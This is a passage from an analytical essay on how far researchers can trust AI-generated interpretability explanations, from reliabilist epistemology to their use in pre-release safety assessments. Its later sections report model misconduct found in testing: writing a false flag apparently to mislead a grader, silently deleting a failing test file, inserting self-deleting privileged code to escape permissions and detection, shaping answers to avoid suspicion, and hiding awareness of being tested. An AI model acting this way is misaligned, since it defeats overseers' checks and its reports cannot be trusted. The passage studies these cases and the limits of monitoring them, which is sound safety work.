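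If this explains much of the instability, researchers may be able to trust what several dictionaries show about a region of the activations, even if they can't trust how it is divided into single features. Paulo and Belrose also treat a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of the features a model uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also argues that matching performance is not enough to show that two dictionaries contain the same features.

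### Many circuits for one behaviour

Circuits have a similar problem. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes earlier work in which circuits changed substantially when researchers paraphrased the prompts or swapped examples for others with the same meaning. Better statistics might reduce some of this variation, but several incompatible circuits can still fit the evidence perfectly, as in Hadad and colleagues' toy network.

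Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this in networks small enough to test every candidate. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program can compute XOR in at least two ways:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Méloux and colleagues used interchange interventions to test two candidate algorithms for XOR on the same network. The algorithms produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps, and both got perfect scores. The researchers also found each algorithm in several places in the network. When they searched for circuits first, they found many different circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

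Suppose an explainer reports one of these algorithms and an intervention test gives it a perfect score. The two methods agree, but the other algorithm would also have scored perfectly. The result is good evidence against explanations that would have failed the test, but it doesn't favour this algorithm over the other. Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a large language model to find out how common such ties are there. They may be rarer because there are more ways to test the model, or more common because it has more components to combine.

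*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons for such ties. *Underspecification* means that the evidence is too limited to separate the explanations. This problem mainly affects methods that look for patterns in activations, and the remedy is to restrict which explanations count, for example by penalising complexity. *Overdetermination* means that the network has several mechanisms, each of which can produce the behaviour on its own. It mainly affects interventions, and researchers then need more targeted ones.

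### When methods disagree

Suppose one judge accepts an explanation and another rejects it. With the error rates from earlier and independent errors, the probability that the explanation is right is

(0.8 × 0.95 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 × 0.70) = 0.038 / 0.080 ≈ 0.48

The second check's rejection lowers the probability that the explanation is right from 0.93 to 0.48, whereas an acceptance would have raised it only to 0.98. Researchers therefore lose a lot of information if they treat a failed second check as a technical problem and don't report it.

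Methods can also seem to disagree because they measure different things. A probe might detect information about gender in a model's activations, while an intervention shows that removing this information doesn't change the model's hiring recommendations. Both results can be right if the model doesn't use the information for this task. Similarly, an attribution graph might show that a component contributes to an answer, although disabling it has no effect. If this is because another part of the model compensates for the loss, disabling both should change the answer.

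If two methods answer the same question but disagree, researchers can look for an experiment in which the rival explanations predict different results. For the two XOR algorithms, this would mean finding an intervention whose result only one of them predicts correctly. If nobody can find such an experiment, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit rather than choosing one arbitrarily.

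Competing explanations can be useful for some decisions even when the evidence doesn't settle which is right. Suppose two methods find different circuits for how a model refuses dangerous requests, but every circuit that fits the evidence includes the same attention head. A developer could reasonably monitor that head for changes during further training. But the developer couldn't be sure that no other part of the model can produce or block a refusal, because the circuits differ in their remaining components.

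## Is a good track record enough, or must each explanation be justified?

Sometimes several explanations fit the evidence, and nobody can think of an experiment that would distinguish them. A researcher may still know how often the explainer has been right before. People rely on thermometers and accountants because of their track records, mostly without checking their results. Philosophers have long argued about whether a good track record is enough to justify a belief, or whether the believer also needs reasons specific to the case.

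### Reliabilism

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) observed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce unjustified beliefs, while perception, memory and careful reasoning usually produce justified ones. He proposed that the difference is reliability, and that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. This view is called process reliabilism.

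On Goldman's view, the process that produces a justified belief must be reliable but need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. The believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable. For example, Goldman says that someone who learned a date from a good source and then forgot the source can still have a justified belief, even though they couldn't defend it. On this view, a researcher who accepts a label from an explainer that is usually right has a justified belief, even if nobody has tested that label.

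Reasoning can't be expected to produce truths from false premises, so Goldman added a condition for it. Reasoning is *conditionally reliable* if its conclusions are mostly true when its inputs are true, and it justifies a conclusion only if the inputs are also justified. An agent that reasons well from thousands of feature labels therefore also needs a reliable source of labels. Goldman concedes in a note that a series of fairly reliable steps can be very unreliable as a whole. If an audit report depends on 20 independent steps that are each right 95% of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

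### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply reliabilism to computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to check. They argue that researchers may believe a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable. Unlike Goldman, they also require a researcher who calls a method reliable to give reasons for thinking so. That requirement leads back to the regress of checking the checker, and they admit they can't say where the chain of reliable processes ends.

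They list four sources of reasons: verification and validation, robustness, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the view to machine learning and adds links to established science and scrutiny by other people. Neither work discusses AI explainers, but each indicator has a plausible counterpart there:

| Indicator | For a simulation or other algorithm | For an AI explainer |
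|---|---|---|
| Verification | The program correctly implements the intended model | The code reads the intended layer and runs the experiments that the report describes |
| Validation | Results match measurements | Explanations match known answers in testbeds and predict the results of new interventions |
| Robustness | Models with different structures give the same result | Explainers with different designs and training data give the same explanation |
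| History | Engineers keep techniques that worked and drop those that failed | Developers publish results for earlier versions, including failed audits |
| Expert knowledge | Specialists choose the assumptions and judge which results are plausible | Researchers choose the tests and question implausible explanations |
| Links to established science | The algorithm uses accepted theories and concepts | Terms such as "deception" have a definition that people can apply to the target's behaviour |
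| Outside scrutiny | Other groups debate and replicate the results | Outsiders can rerun the explainer and dispute its explanations |

These indicators differ in strength. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic. They consider verification and validation stronger because these rest on mathematics. To illustrate robustness, they describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and the other of populations linked by travel. The simulations closely agreed on when the epidemic would peak, although the second had 5–10% more of the population infected. The agreement on timing is informative because the two models had different structures.

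Durán denies that accuracy alone makes an algorithm reliable. His example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, using more than 1,850 ID photos. Durán treats its score of 0.954 as about 95% accuracy, though the score is strictly the chance that the network ranks a random criminal's photo above a random non-criminal's. When the researchers assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had found some real pattern in the photos. Durán argues that nobody was justified in believing its verdicts, because it used nothing that is known about crime or how societies define it.

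A simpler diagnosis is that the network's accuracy was measured on unrepresentative photos. The photos of criminals may have differed from those of non-criminals in ways that the two groups' faces in the street do not, and Durán doubts that the accuracy would hold on larger and more diverse data. If it did hold for people in general, a reliabilist would find it hard to explain why the verdicts were unjustified. Scores for feature labels can also be high because of how researchers chose the test passages.

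Durán's favourable example is BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system whose users identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The system drew on established biomedical knowledge, but other researchers warned that the drug could harm patients with weak immune systems, and laboratories tested it further. Much of the support for baricitinib therefore came from evidence about the drug itself, which the system's track record could not have provided.

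*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) states the view more cautiously. It holds that a reliable process gives people reasons to use its outputs when they deliberate and act, but that these reasons are *defeasible*, meaning later evidence can override them. On this version, an interpreting system's good record would entitle a researcher to start from its explanation, but a failed intervention would still count against that explanation.

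### Reasons about the case at hand

Reliabilism is an *externalist* theory because it holds that facts unknown to the believer can justify a belief. *Internalists* hold that only reasons the believer has access to can justify it. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that people who must answer for a decision need such reasons. A system's reliability can't guide someone who has no way of finding out whether the system is reliable.

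They also argue that reliability is a property of the person and the system together. In their example, a rescue robot's display reads "door, 100%". An inexperienced user is certain there is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits stays cautious, so the same output leads only the second user to a reliable belief. A researcher may read the label "references to Texas" as a rough summary of a feature's strongest activations, while a regulator takes it as a full account of what the feature does. A track record based on how researchers use labels would then overstate how reliable the regulator's beliefs are.

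Internalism doesn't by itself require a separate justification for each explanation. A researcher who has seen an audit in which 950 of 1,000 labels were right has an accessible reason to believe the next label, even though the reason isn't specific to that label. Anyone who demands specific reasons in each case therefore needs another argument.

One such argument is that someone who relies only on the record believes the 50 wrong labels as firmly as the 950 right ones, because the record is the same for all of them. Intervening on a particular feature can show whether its label is right. This check matters little to a researcher who searches the labels for promising features and expects a few false leads, but much more to a developer who is about to release a model because one label sounds harmless.

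Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that a medical system's reliability can justify a doctor in believing its output, but is not enough to justify acting on it.

### The clairvoyant

Laurence BonJour argued in 1980 that reliability is not enough even for belief. He imagined Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against having this power. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York, but he has no other reason to believe it. The belief is justified under Goldman's simple formula. BonJour thought it irrational, because from Norman's point of view it is an accident that the belief is true. Rabinowitz (2006), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, takes the case to indicate that a reliable process is not sufficient for justification.

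A regulator could easily be in Norman's position. Suppose a company gives her a reading from a new activation reader, and she believes it without having seen any tests of the reader. She has no more reason to believe the reading if the reader is right 99% of the time than if it is right 20% of the time.

Goldman's 1979 paper contains the beginning of a reply. Jones has accurate memories of being seven, but his parents, whom he has good reason to trust, tell him falsely that he had amnesia at that age and that his memories are invented. Jones still believes his memories. Goldman agrees that these beliefs are unjustified, although memory is a reliable process. He therefore adds the condition that the believer must not have another reliable process available that would have led him to give up the belief. Jones fails this condition because he could have thought through what his parents told him.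 Goldman later applied the same idea to Norman, who could have reasoned that if he were clairvoyant, he would have seen some sign of it by now.

How much this condition requires depends on what counts as available. Goldman includes recalling evidence one already has and working out what it implies, but doubts that people must always gather new evidence. An auditor who knows that activation oracles' stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones would have to take this into account, but would not have to run a new intervention on every feature. The condition does less to protect a regulator who has never heard of confabulation, because she has nothing relevant to recall. Durán and Formanek's requirement covers her case more directly, since she can't give any reasons for calling the reader reliable.

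### Is the explainer 95% or 40% reliable?

A process can be reliable only as an instance of a type of process, and the process that produces any belief belongs to many types. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman presented this as the *generality problem* for reliabilism in 1998. Someone who sees a maple tree through a window is using vision, but also vision in good light, and the recognition of trees by their leaves. Each type may have a different success rate. Goldman had already noticed the difficulty in 1979. A type so narrow that it has only one instance is either completely reliable or completely unreliable.

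Suppose, hypothetically, that reviewers check 1,000 of an explainer's labels and find 950 right. Forty of the labels are about deception, and only 16 of those are right. Five of the 40 belong to features that are active mainly in dialogue, and four of those five are right. The explainer now labels another feature "concealing information from the user", and this feature is also active mainly in dialogue. These are the candidate records, with 95% Wilson intervals that treat the checked labels as random samples:

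| Type of label | Right | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 950 of 1,000 | 95% | 93–96% |
| Labels not about deception | 934 of 960 | 97% | 96–98% |
| Labels about deception | 16 of 40 | 40% | 26–55% |
| Labels about deception in dialogue | 4 of 5 | 80% | 38–96% |

95% is the right estimate for a randomly drawn label that nobody has read yet. Once the researcher sees that the label is about deception, 40% is a better estimate because it accounts for the label's topic, which clearly makes a difference. The problem is hard to see in the overall figure because 96% of the labels are about other things.

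By the same reasoning, she should perhaps move on to the 80% for dialogue, but that figure rests on five labels. A statistician would combine the two records and give the narrower one more weight as it grows. For example, she could treat the 40% rate as if it were worth ten extra labels:

(4 + 0.4 × 10) / (5 + 10) ≈ 53%

Ten is a guess here. With many groups of labels, she could estimate the number from how much the success rates differ between groups.

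This gives the researcher a sensible estimate, but it doesn't settle which type decides whether her belief is justified. Conee and Feldman asked for a rule that is principled, gives plausible verdicts, and doesn't rely on the idea of justification, which reliabilism is supposed to explain. Goldman tentatively suggested that the relevant processes should be neutral about content. Otherwise "believing whatever the Pope asserts" would be a separate process, and a perfectly reliable one if the Pope were infallible. But a content-neutral rule would also prevent "labels about deception" from being a separate process, so the explainer would count as 95% reliable even on deception, where it is usually wrong.

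Another reply is that the user's purpose determines the relevant type. Someone looking for features about sport can use the 97% rate, while someone auditing for deception needs the 40% rate. This fits how engineers treat instruments, but computational reliabilism doesn't yet have a rule for choosing the type. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises the problem for medicine. It objects to the proposal that people should defer to whichever is more reliable, a doctor or a machine-learning system, because the answer can depend on the level of abstraction at which they are compared.

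Durán says that an algorithm may be only *locally* reliable, and cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. He describes it as successful in the United States, though he notes reports that IBM exaggerated many of its claims. In South Korea and Denmark, however, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis. An explainer with a good record on one family of language models might similarly fail on another.

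The generality problem affects internalists as well as reliabilists, because an internalist who offers a track record as a reason also has to say which record it is. But internalists have one advantage, because the researcher's reasons can include several records, along with how much evidence there is for each.

### A source that certifies itself

Jonathan Vogel (2000) and Stewart Cohen (2002) raised another objection, known as *bootstrapping*. In Vogel's example, Roxanne believes whatever her car's petrol gauge shows. The gauge is reliable, but she has never checked it. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is reliable.

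Each step seems acceptable to a reliabilist. The gauge is reliable, so her beliefs about the tank are justified, and generalising from many cases is a reasonable way to learn. But she has learned nothing about the gauge, because she would have reached the same conclusion if it had been stuck on "full".

A researcher could do the same with an explainer. She reads 1,000 labels, believes each one, and records 1,000 successes. If *r* is her initial probability that the explainer is reliable, the new probability is

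(*r* × 1) / (*r* × 1 + (1 − *r*) × 1) = *r*

Both 1s are the probability of a perfect score, which was certain whether or not the explainer was reliable, so the test gives her no reason to change her estimate of its reliability.

Nobody would publish this test, but a judge that shares most of the explainer's errors comes close to it. Suppose an explanation has an 80% chance of being right, and the judge accepts 95% of right explanations and 90% of wrong ones. If it accepts this explanation, the probability rises only to

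(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90) ≈ 81%

The earlier example of a judge that accepted only 30% of wrong explanations gave 93%.

A reliabilist can reply that bootstrapping is an unreliable process, since anyone who applied it to many gauges would approve the broken ones too. But bootstrapping from a *reliable* gauge never leads to a false conclusion, so whether the reply works depends on which type of process Roxanne used, which is the generality problem again. Cohen considered requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it. This blocks bootstrapping, but it is then hard to see how anyone could learn that their first source is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* concludes that no solution seems completely satisfactory.

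Researchers can avoid the worst of the problem, without solving it, by counting a success towards an explainer's record only if it came from a test that a bad explainer would probably have failed. A correct prediction about a new intervention counts, but approval by a judge that saw the same passages and learned from the same data as the explainer may not.

### Relying on experts

People already believe much that they can't check. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all of the work. He argued that if someone has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, they also have good reasons to believe the claim. Otherwise, we would have to say that nobody knows the result of the experiment, even though the team established it.

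Hardwig's principle assumes that the expert has the reasons and that other people have grounds to think so. Each physicist could defend a part of the paper to colleagues in the same specialty. An interpretability agent that keeps its code and results is similar, because specialists can examine them. An activation reader fits the principle less well, because usually nobody has an argument for its claims. Anyone who believes it relies on its track record, much as people rely on an instrument.

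In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. The layperson can look at how well the experts argue, what credentials they have, whether they have a stake in the answer, how often they have been right, and whether other experts agree with them. Goldman considered track records especially promising, because some claims that only experts can make become easy for others to check later. For example, a layperson who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day.

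An explainer can build a track record only with claims that have observable consequences. For example, anyone can test the claim that replacing Texas with California will change the model's answer to Sacramento by making the replacement. The claim that the model regarded a request as a trick is testable only if someone works out what the model would do differently if the claim were false. A record of successful predictions about answers is therefore weaker support for claims about what a model believed than for new predictions about answers.

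Schmidt and Blatt think most users need institutions to judge experts and systems for them. They propose independent certifiers, who apply public standards and are open to criticism. Developers would give the certifiers a *construction model* that lists a system's main parts, the design choices, the problems the developers expect, and what they have done about them. Schmidt and Blatt credit Ramón Alvarado with the point that people need some information about how a system works to understand where its errors might come from.

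The construction model for an activation reader would include which model's activations the developers trained it on. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles were worst at naming a secret present throughout their training, so a certifier who knew the training history would have reason to test for that weakness. Justifying reliance on a track record therefore still requires some knowledge of how the explainer works.

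### Between a general record and a full review

Several middle positions use track records but do not treat every explanation alike. One is to keep a separate record for each type of claim, such as labels about deception, accounts of attention heads, or reports that something is absent. Reviewers need about 30 random checks without an error to show that at most 10% of one type is wrong, so ten types would take about 300 checks.

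Researchers would have to define the types before seeing the results, because with enough types, some will look good by chance. If an explainer were 95% reliable on each of 100 types, and reviewers checked 40 labels of each, about 13 types would have perfect scores. The checked cases must also resemble the cases the record will be applied to. For claims about hidden objectives, most cases with known answers come from testbeds with planted behaviours, so the record's usefulness depends on how well those results carry over to behaviours that weren't planted.

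A second position is that the explainer should give a probability with each explanation. The probabilities need to be calibrated, but overall calibration is not enough. An explainer that attached "95%" to every label in the example above would be perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 labels but badly overconfident about the 40 on deception. The identical probabilities also wouldn't help anyone find the 50 errors. Researchers would need to test calibration separately for each important type of claim and check that right explanations get higher probabilities than wrong ones. They would need to repeat these tests if developers later reward the explainer for sounding confident.

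The third position is to rely on the track record for most explanations and review them individually when the stakes are high. Schmidt and Blatt argue that higher stakes require greater reliability, using a well-known example. A driver remembers that the bank is open on Saturdays and decides to come back the next day. This memory seems good enough if a late deposit would mean a small fine, but the driver ought to check the opening hours if a late deposit would mean disaster. Philosophers dispute whether the stakes change what the driver knows or only what the driver should do, but on both views the driver should check.

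If *p* is the probability that an explanation is right, *L* is the cost of acting on a wrong one, and *c* is the cost of a review that would catch the mistake, a review is worth its cost when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose a review costs $20. If a mistake would waste $200 of a researcher's time, she can skip the review whenever *p*, the probability that the explanation is correct, is above 90%. If a mistake would cost $2 million, *p* would have to be above 99.999%. Reviewers would need about 300,000 checks without an error to establish a record that good, so it is much cheaper to review the explanation itself.

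This calculation also helps with an objection from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who holds that some errors are so serious that they should undermine trust in an algorithm, however rare they are. In a later paper, Durán responds by proposing conditions designed to prevent such errors. But nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an explainer won't miss a dangerous mechanism. Individual review doesn't prevent a rare error, but it can limit the harm if someone chose to review the explanation that contains it.

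Choosing what to review is the weak point. In the example, reviewing all 40 labels about deception would take less than seven hours and would expose the 24 wrong ones. But the other 960 labels include 26 more errors, and one of those might be a deception feature labelled "polite refusals". A random sample of 100 from the 960 would have about a 10% chance of including it. To justify this position, researchers would need evidence that their way of choosing cases catches most of the dangerous ones. They could test this by planting features with misleading labels and counting how many reach a reviewer. They would also need to show that the reviewers recognise those labels as wrong.

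Reviewing each explanation also requires that someone be able to check it, and an explanation of a large circuit may be too complex to check. The reviewer then has to rely on the explainer's record with simpler explanations, even though the stakes may be highest for the complex ones.

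## How are machine-made interpretations used in safety decisions, and what do those uses require?

Some developers now use machine-made interpretations when assessing new models before release. Anthropic reports on this in its *system cards*, which describe how it tested each model. For Claude Opus 4.6, it experimented with activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in its safety assessment. In April 2026, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview included about 30 pages on the model's internals.

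Comparable work at other companies has mostly had different aims. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes small classifiers that read Gemini's activations to detect misuse. The classifiers produce a score instead of an explanation, so developers can measure their error rate on labelled examples. In 2025, OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to study why training a model on bad advice in one area made it misbehave in others, but this work was not part of a release decision.

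How reliable an interpretation has to be depends on what a developer does with it. A wrong suggestion wastes an hour or so of an investigator's time, but a wrong assurance that a danger is absent could lead the developer to release a dangerous model.

### Suggesting a hypothesis

An interpretation needs the least trust when someone will test it anyway. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used readings from a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) when they traced Opus 4.6's answers in Russian to faulty training examples, which anyone can check without trusting the NLA.

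An investigator looking for causes can accept a low success rate. If one interpretation in five leads to a real cause and each takes an hour to test, the investigator finds a cause about every five hours. The main question is whether a simpler method would find it sooner. When Anthropic tried to explain why some kinds of misbehaviour became more common during Mythos Preview's later training, it had difficulty tracing the change to particular internal features. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data found examples that had reinforced the behaviour.

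### Pointing an investigator to a transcript

Anthropic also used SAE features to search Mythos Preview's training transcripts for misconduct:

1. An automated pipeline identified features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress.
2. A program flagged transcripts in which one of these features was unusually active, above the 99th percentile of a comparison set.
3. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the researchers removed groups with an uninteresting cause, such as fiction about the concept.
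4. Researchers read the most concerning groups themselves.

In one transcript, the model's task required it to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a tool for doing so, and it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it did this. The transcript showed what the model had done, so nobody had to decide whether the label was right or whether the model felt anything like guilt. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the model in this case could teach it to ignore restrictions elsewhere.

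A search like this can be useful even with many false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 transcripts contain misconduct, and that a tool flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It flags 40 + 498 = 538 transcripts, of which only about one in 13 contains misconduct. At ten minutes each, people can read them in about 90 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 hours for the full set. But the tool misses ten transcripts that contain misconduct, and nobody reads those.

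Anthropic sometimes changed training to fix problems that the search uncovered, but never used the features directly as a training signal. This was sensible, because penalising a feature could teach a model to misbehave without activating that feature.

### Claims about what a model believed or intended

In a training task, Mythos Preview had to avoid macros. It used them anyway and put the line `No_macro_used=True` at the top of its script. The NLA readings described this as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about one.

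The transcript already showed that the line was false and served no purpose in the program. The NLA added the claim that the model had a grader in mind. Anthropic did not test whether this awareness affected what the model wrote.

In another case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and did not mention this in its report. NLA readings at about 10% of tokens referred to a grader, but the researchers found no SAE feature representing a grader. They were inclined to trust the NLA and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature.

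They may be right, but if a matching feature would have counted as support, its absence should count at least slightly against the reading. The instructions also told the model that most of its reward came from passing the tests, so an NLA could have mentioned a grader simply because the prompt was about rewards.

In a third case, from real use inside Anthropic, an early version of Mythos Preview lacked permission to edit some files, so it inserted code that would run with greater privileges into a configuration file. The code deleted itself afterwards, and a comment explained that this would keep later file comparisons clean. According to the NLA, the model was cleaning up "to avoid detection". A feature associated with concealed or deceptive actions was also active.

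Here the tools added more, because the model's comment gave an innocent explanation. But Karvonen and colleagues want researchers to test this kind of claim about belief by experiment where possible. For example, researchers could give the model the permissions it needs and see whether it still deletes the code. If it deletes the code just as often, tidiness becomes a more plausible motive.

Seeing that a feature is active isn't enough to tell which way it pushes the model. Anthropic studied a transcript in which the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Strengthening the feature made the model search less, because it more often refused the task as unsafe. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model then used ordinary methods. Someone who saw only that the feature was active might have concluded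 that it was driving the search.

Anthropic concluded from its analysis that the early versions were aware that their actions were deceptive. This conclusion affected how it described the incidents, but apparently not whether it released the model. The company changed the training several times with the behaviour in mind, and it says it limited access to Mythos Preview largely because of the model's skill at cyberattacks.

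### Claims that a danger is absent

Behavioural tests are less informative if a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic used NLA readings to estimate how often Mythos Preview suspected this without saying so, and reported a rate of about 29% on its main set of behavioural tests. Anthropic considered this low enough, given its other evidence, to believe it had a "reasonably comprehensive understanding" of how the model behaves in extreme cases.

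The figure depends on what one counts. The readings showed suspicion in 7.6% of the model's turns, with another 9.4% ambiguous. They showed unspoken suspicion in 28.7% of separate conversations, which is apparently the source of the 29%. They also showed it in more than half of complete investigations, which can include several conversations, though some investigations included open discussion of testing towards the end.

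The NLA found suspicion of being tested in only seven of about 2,700 turns from transcripts of ordinary use within Anthropic, so it doesn't find such suspicion everywhere. But a simpler probe for test awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the NLA.

Neither comparison shows how much suspicion the NLA missed. If it detected only half the cases and had no false alarms, the true share would be nearly 60%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using such rates only to compare models or tests, but Anthropic relied on the rate itself and had not measured it in earlier models.

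Anthropic got better evidence by suppressing the directions that represent test awareness in the activations of an early version of the model, then repeating its behavioural tests. The model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful instructions, but deception and power-seeking changed little. This suggests that most of the good behaviour did not depend on the model suspecting a test, although the intervention could suppress only the kind of awareness that those directions represent.

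Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a much broader claim of absence, arguing that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. This term means serious bad aims that affect a model's behaviour widely and that nobody has noticed. The report supports its conclusion with four claims, which draw on experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models, and the alignment assessment. Each claim supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on how independent the four are. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may suspect they are being tested more often than it believes.

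Finding no problem in a model had already proved less informative than it seemed. Before allowing wide internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had its alignment, interpretability and security teams review the model for 24 hours. They found no coherent bad aims, and Anthropic still thinks that finding was correct. But the most concerning behaviour, such as the cover-ups, emerged only during later use. Anthropic says the review did not test the model hard enough in long tasks.

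Anthropic later changed its risk rating because of incidents. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised the rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept it at "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees with that rating for the November models, but calls such ratings "a function of vibes" because no fixed rule connects the evidence to the result.

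Developers may have to rely more on interpretability as behavioural tests become less informative. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its companion, Fable 5.2, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company also draws on training monitoring, internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research.

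The tool from the transcript search shows what this use requires. It misses 20% of misconduct. If these misses were random, it would almost certainly catch at least one of 50 cases of the same behaviour. But suppose it misses 20% because it has no feature for one kind of misconduct in five. It then misses all 50 cases of that kind, and searching more transcripts doesn't help. If the probability of a particular danger was 1% before the search, and the tool has a 20% chance of being blind to it, a clean result lowers the probability to

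(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99) ≈ 0.2%

This assumes the best case, in which the tool gives no false alarms and never misses a danger it is capable of detecting. A clean result can therefore reduce the odds of the danger by at most a factor of five, which is useful but far from enough if the danger is catastrophic and the developer has no other evidence.

### Nanda and Amodei on reliable detection

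Neel Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that researchers are unlikely to get beyond this kind of partial protection. He doubted that any current line of research would produce highly reliable ways to check systems far more capable than people. Interpretability methods make errors, and researchers who find nothing can't easily show that they haven't missed something. But he also thought behavioural tests were not enough, since a capable deceptive system could learn to pass them, and he recommended interpretability as one layer of protection among several.

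In the calculation above, a second tool with the same blind-spot rate would reduce the odds by another factor of five only if its blind spots were independent of the first tool's. Two tools that rely on the same dictionary of features would therefore be a poor choice of layers.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was more hopeful in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compared the goal to an MRI scan that would have a high chance of revealing problems such as a tendency to deceive or seek power. Developers could scan a model, train it to fix what they found, and scan it again. He wanted Anthropic to be able to use interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argued that looking inside a model could in principle help predict what it would do in situations nobody can test directly.

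Amodei and Nanda disagree less than they seem to. A method that detects most problems could still miss a few important ones, and Nanda also thinks interpretability is worth pursuing. They differ mainly on how reliable it can become, and the evidence since then is mixed. NLAs helped an auditing agent find a planted objective without access to the training data, which supports Amodei's hope. But in the CHIVE experiments, activation readers added nothing to what a capable model could predict from the transcript. Neither result shows how many kinds of danger the tools miss in a frontier model, and any assurance of safety would depend on that.

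### What a safety report should state

Besides sampling by hand, Barez and colleagues propose four guardrails for automated interpretability: calibrated confidence, adversarial tests, stated error rates, and re-evaluation after changes. The Mythos Preview card shows what each could add.

If a concept appears consistently in the NLA's output, especially at several tokens, Anthropic considers that "solid evidence" that the concept is present in the activations. Calibrated confidence would require Anthropic to report how often such repeated claims had proved true in cases with known answers. Anthropic also warns that the NLA's output may contain made-up details. An error rate for each kind of claim would show the public how often this happens. It would have to count missed cases as well as false alarms.

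Researchers could test the NLA adversarially by training a model to suspect it is being tested while hiding signs of that suspicion, then measuring how often the NLA still detects it. Re-evaluation matters because Anthropic ran its internal analyses on various early versions of Mythos Preview, and it cautions that the behaviour they illustrate may not fully represent the final model. Repeating the most important analyses on the released version would show which conclusions still hold.

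Karvonen and colleagues suggest separating what the transcript already showed from what only the tool revealed. This would clarify another of Anthropic's cases, in which the model had instructions not to read certain database records. One of its searches was too broad and returned the answer to its task. The model submitted that answer and widened its stated margin of error, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

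The transcript alone shows the search, the use of the answer and the attempt to avoid suspicion. Features related to avoiding suspicion were consistent with the transcript. The tools mainly added support for the claim that the search was an accident, since no concerning feature was active when the model wrote the search. Presenting the two kinds of evidence separately would show readers that the case for an accident depends partly on no concerning feature being active, although the autoencoder may not have had a feature for every kind of bad intention.

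No major AI law appears to require any of this. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) commits signatories to state-of-the-art evaluations. Neither sets an acceptable error rate for an AI system's explanation of another model. Amodei suggested in his 2025 essay that governments could require companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. The public would then learn which tools a company used, but would also need the tools' error rates to judge how much to trust a test that found no problems.
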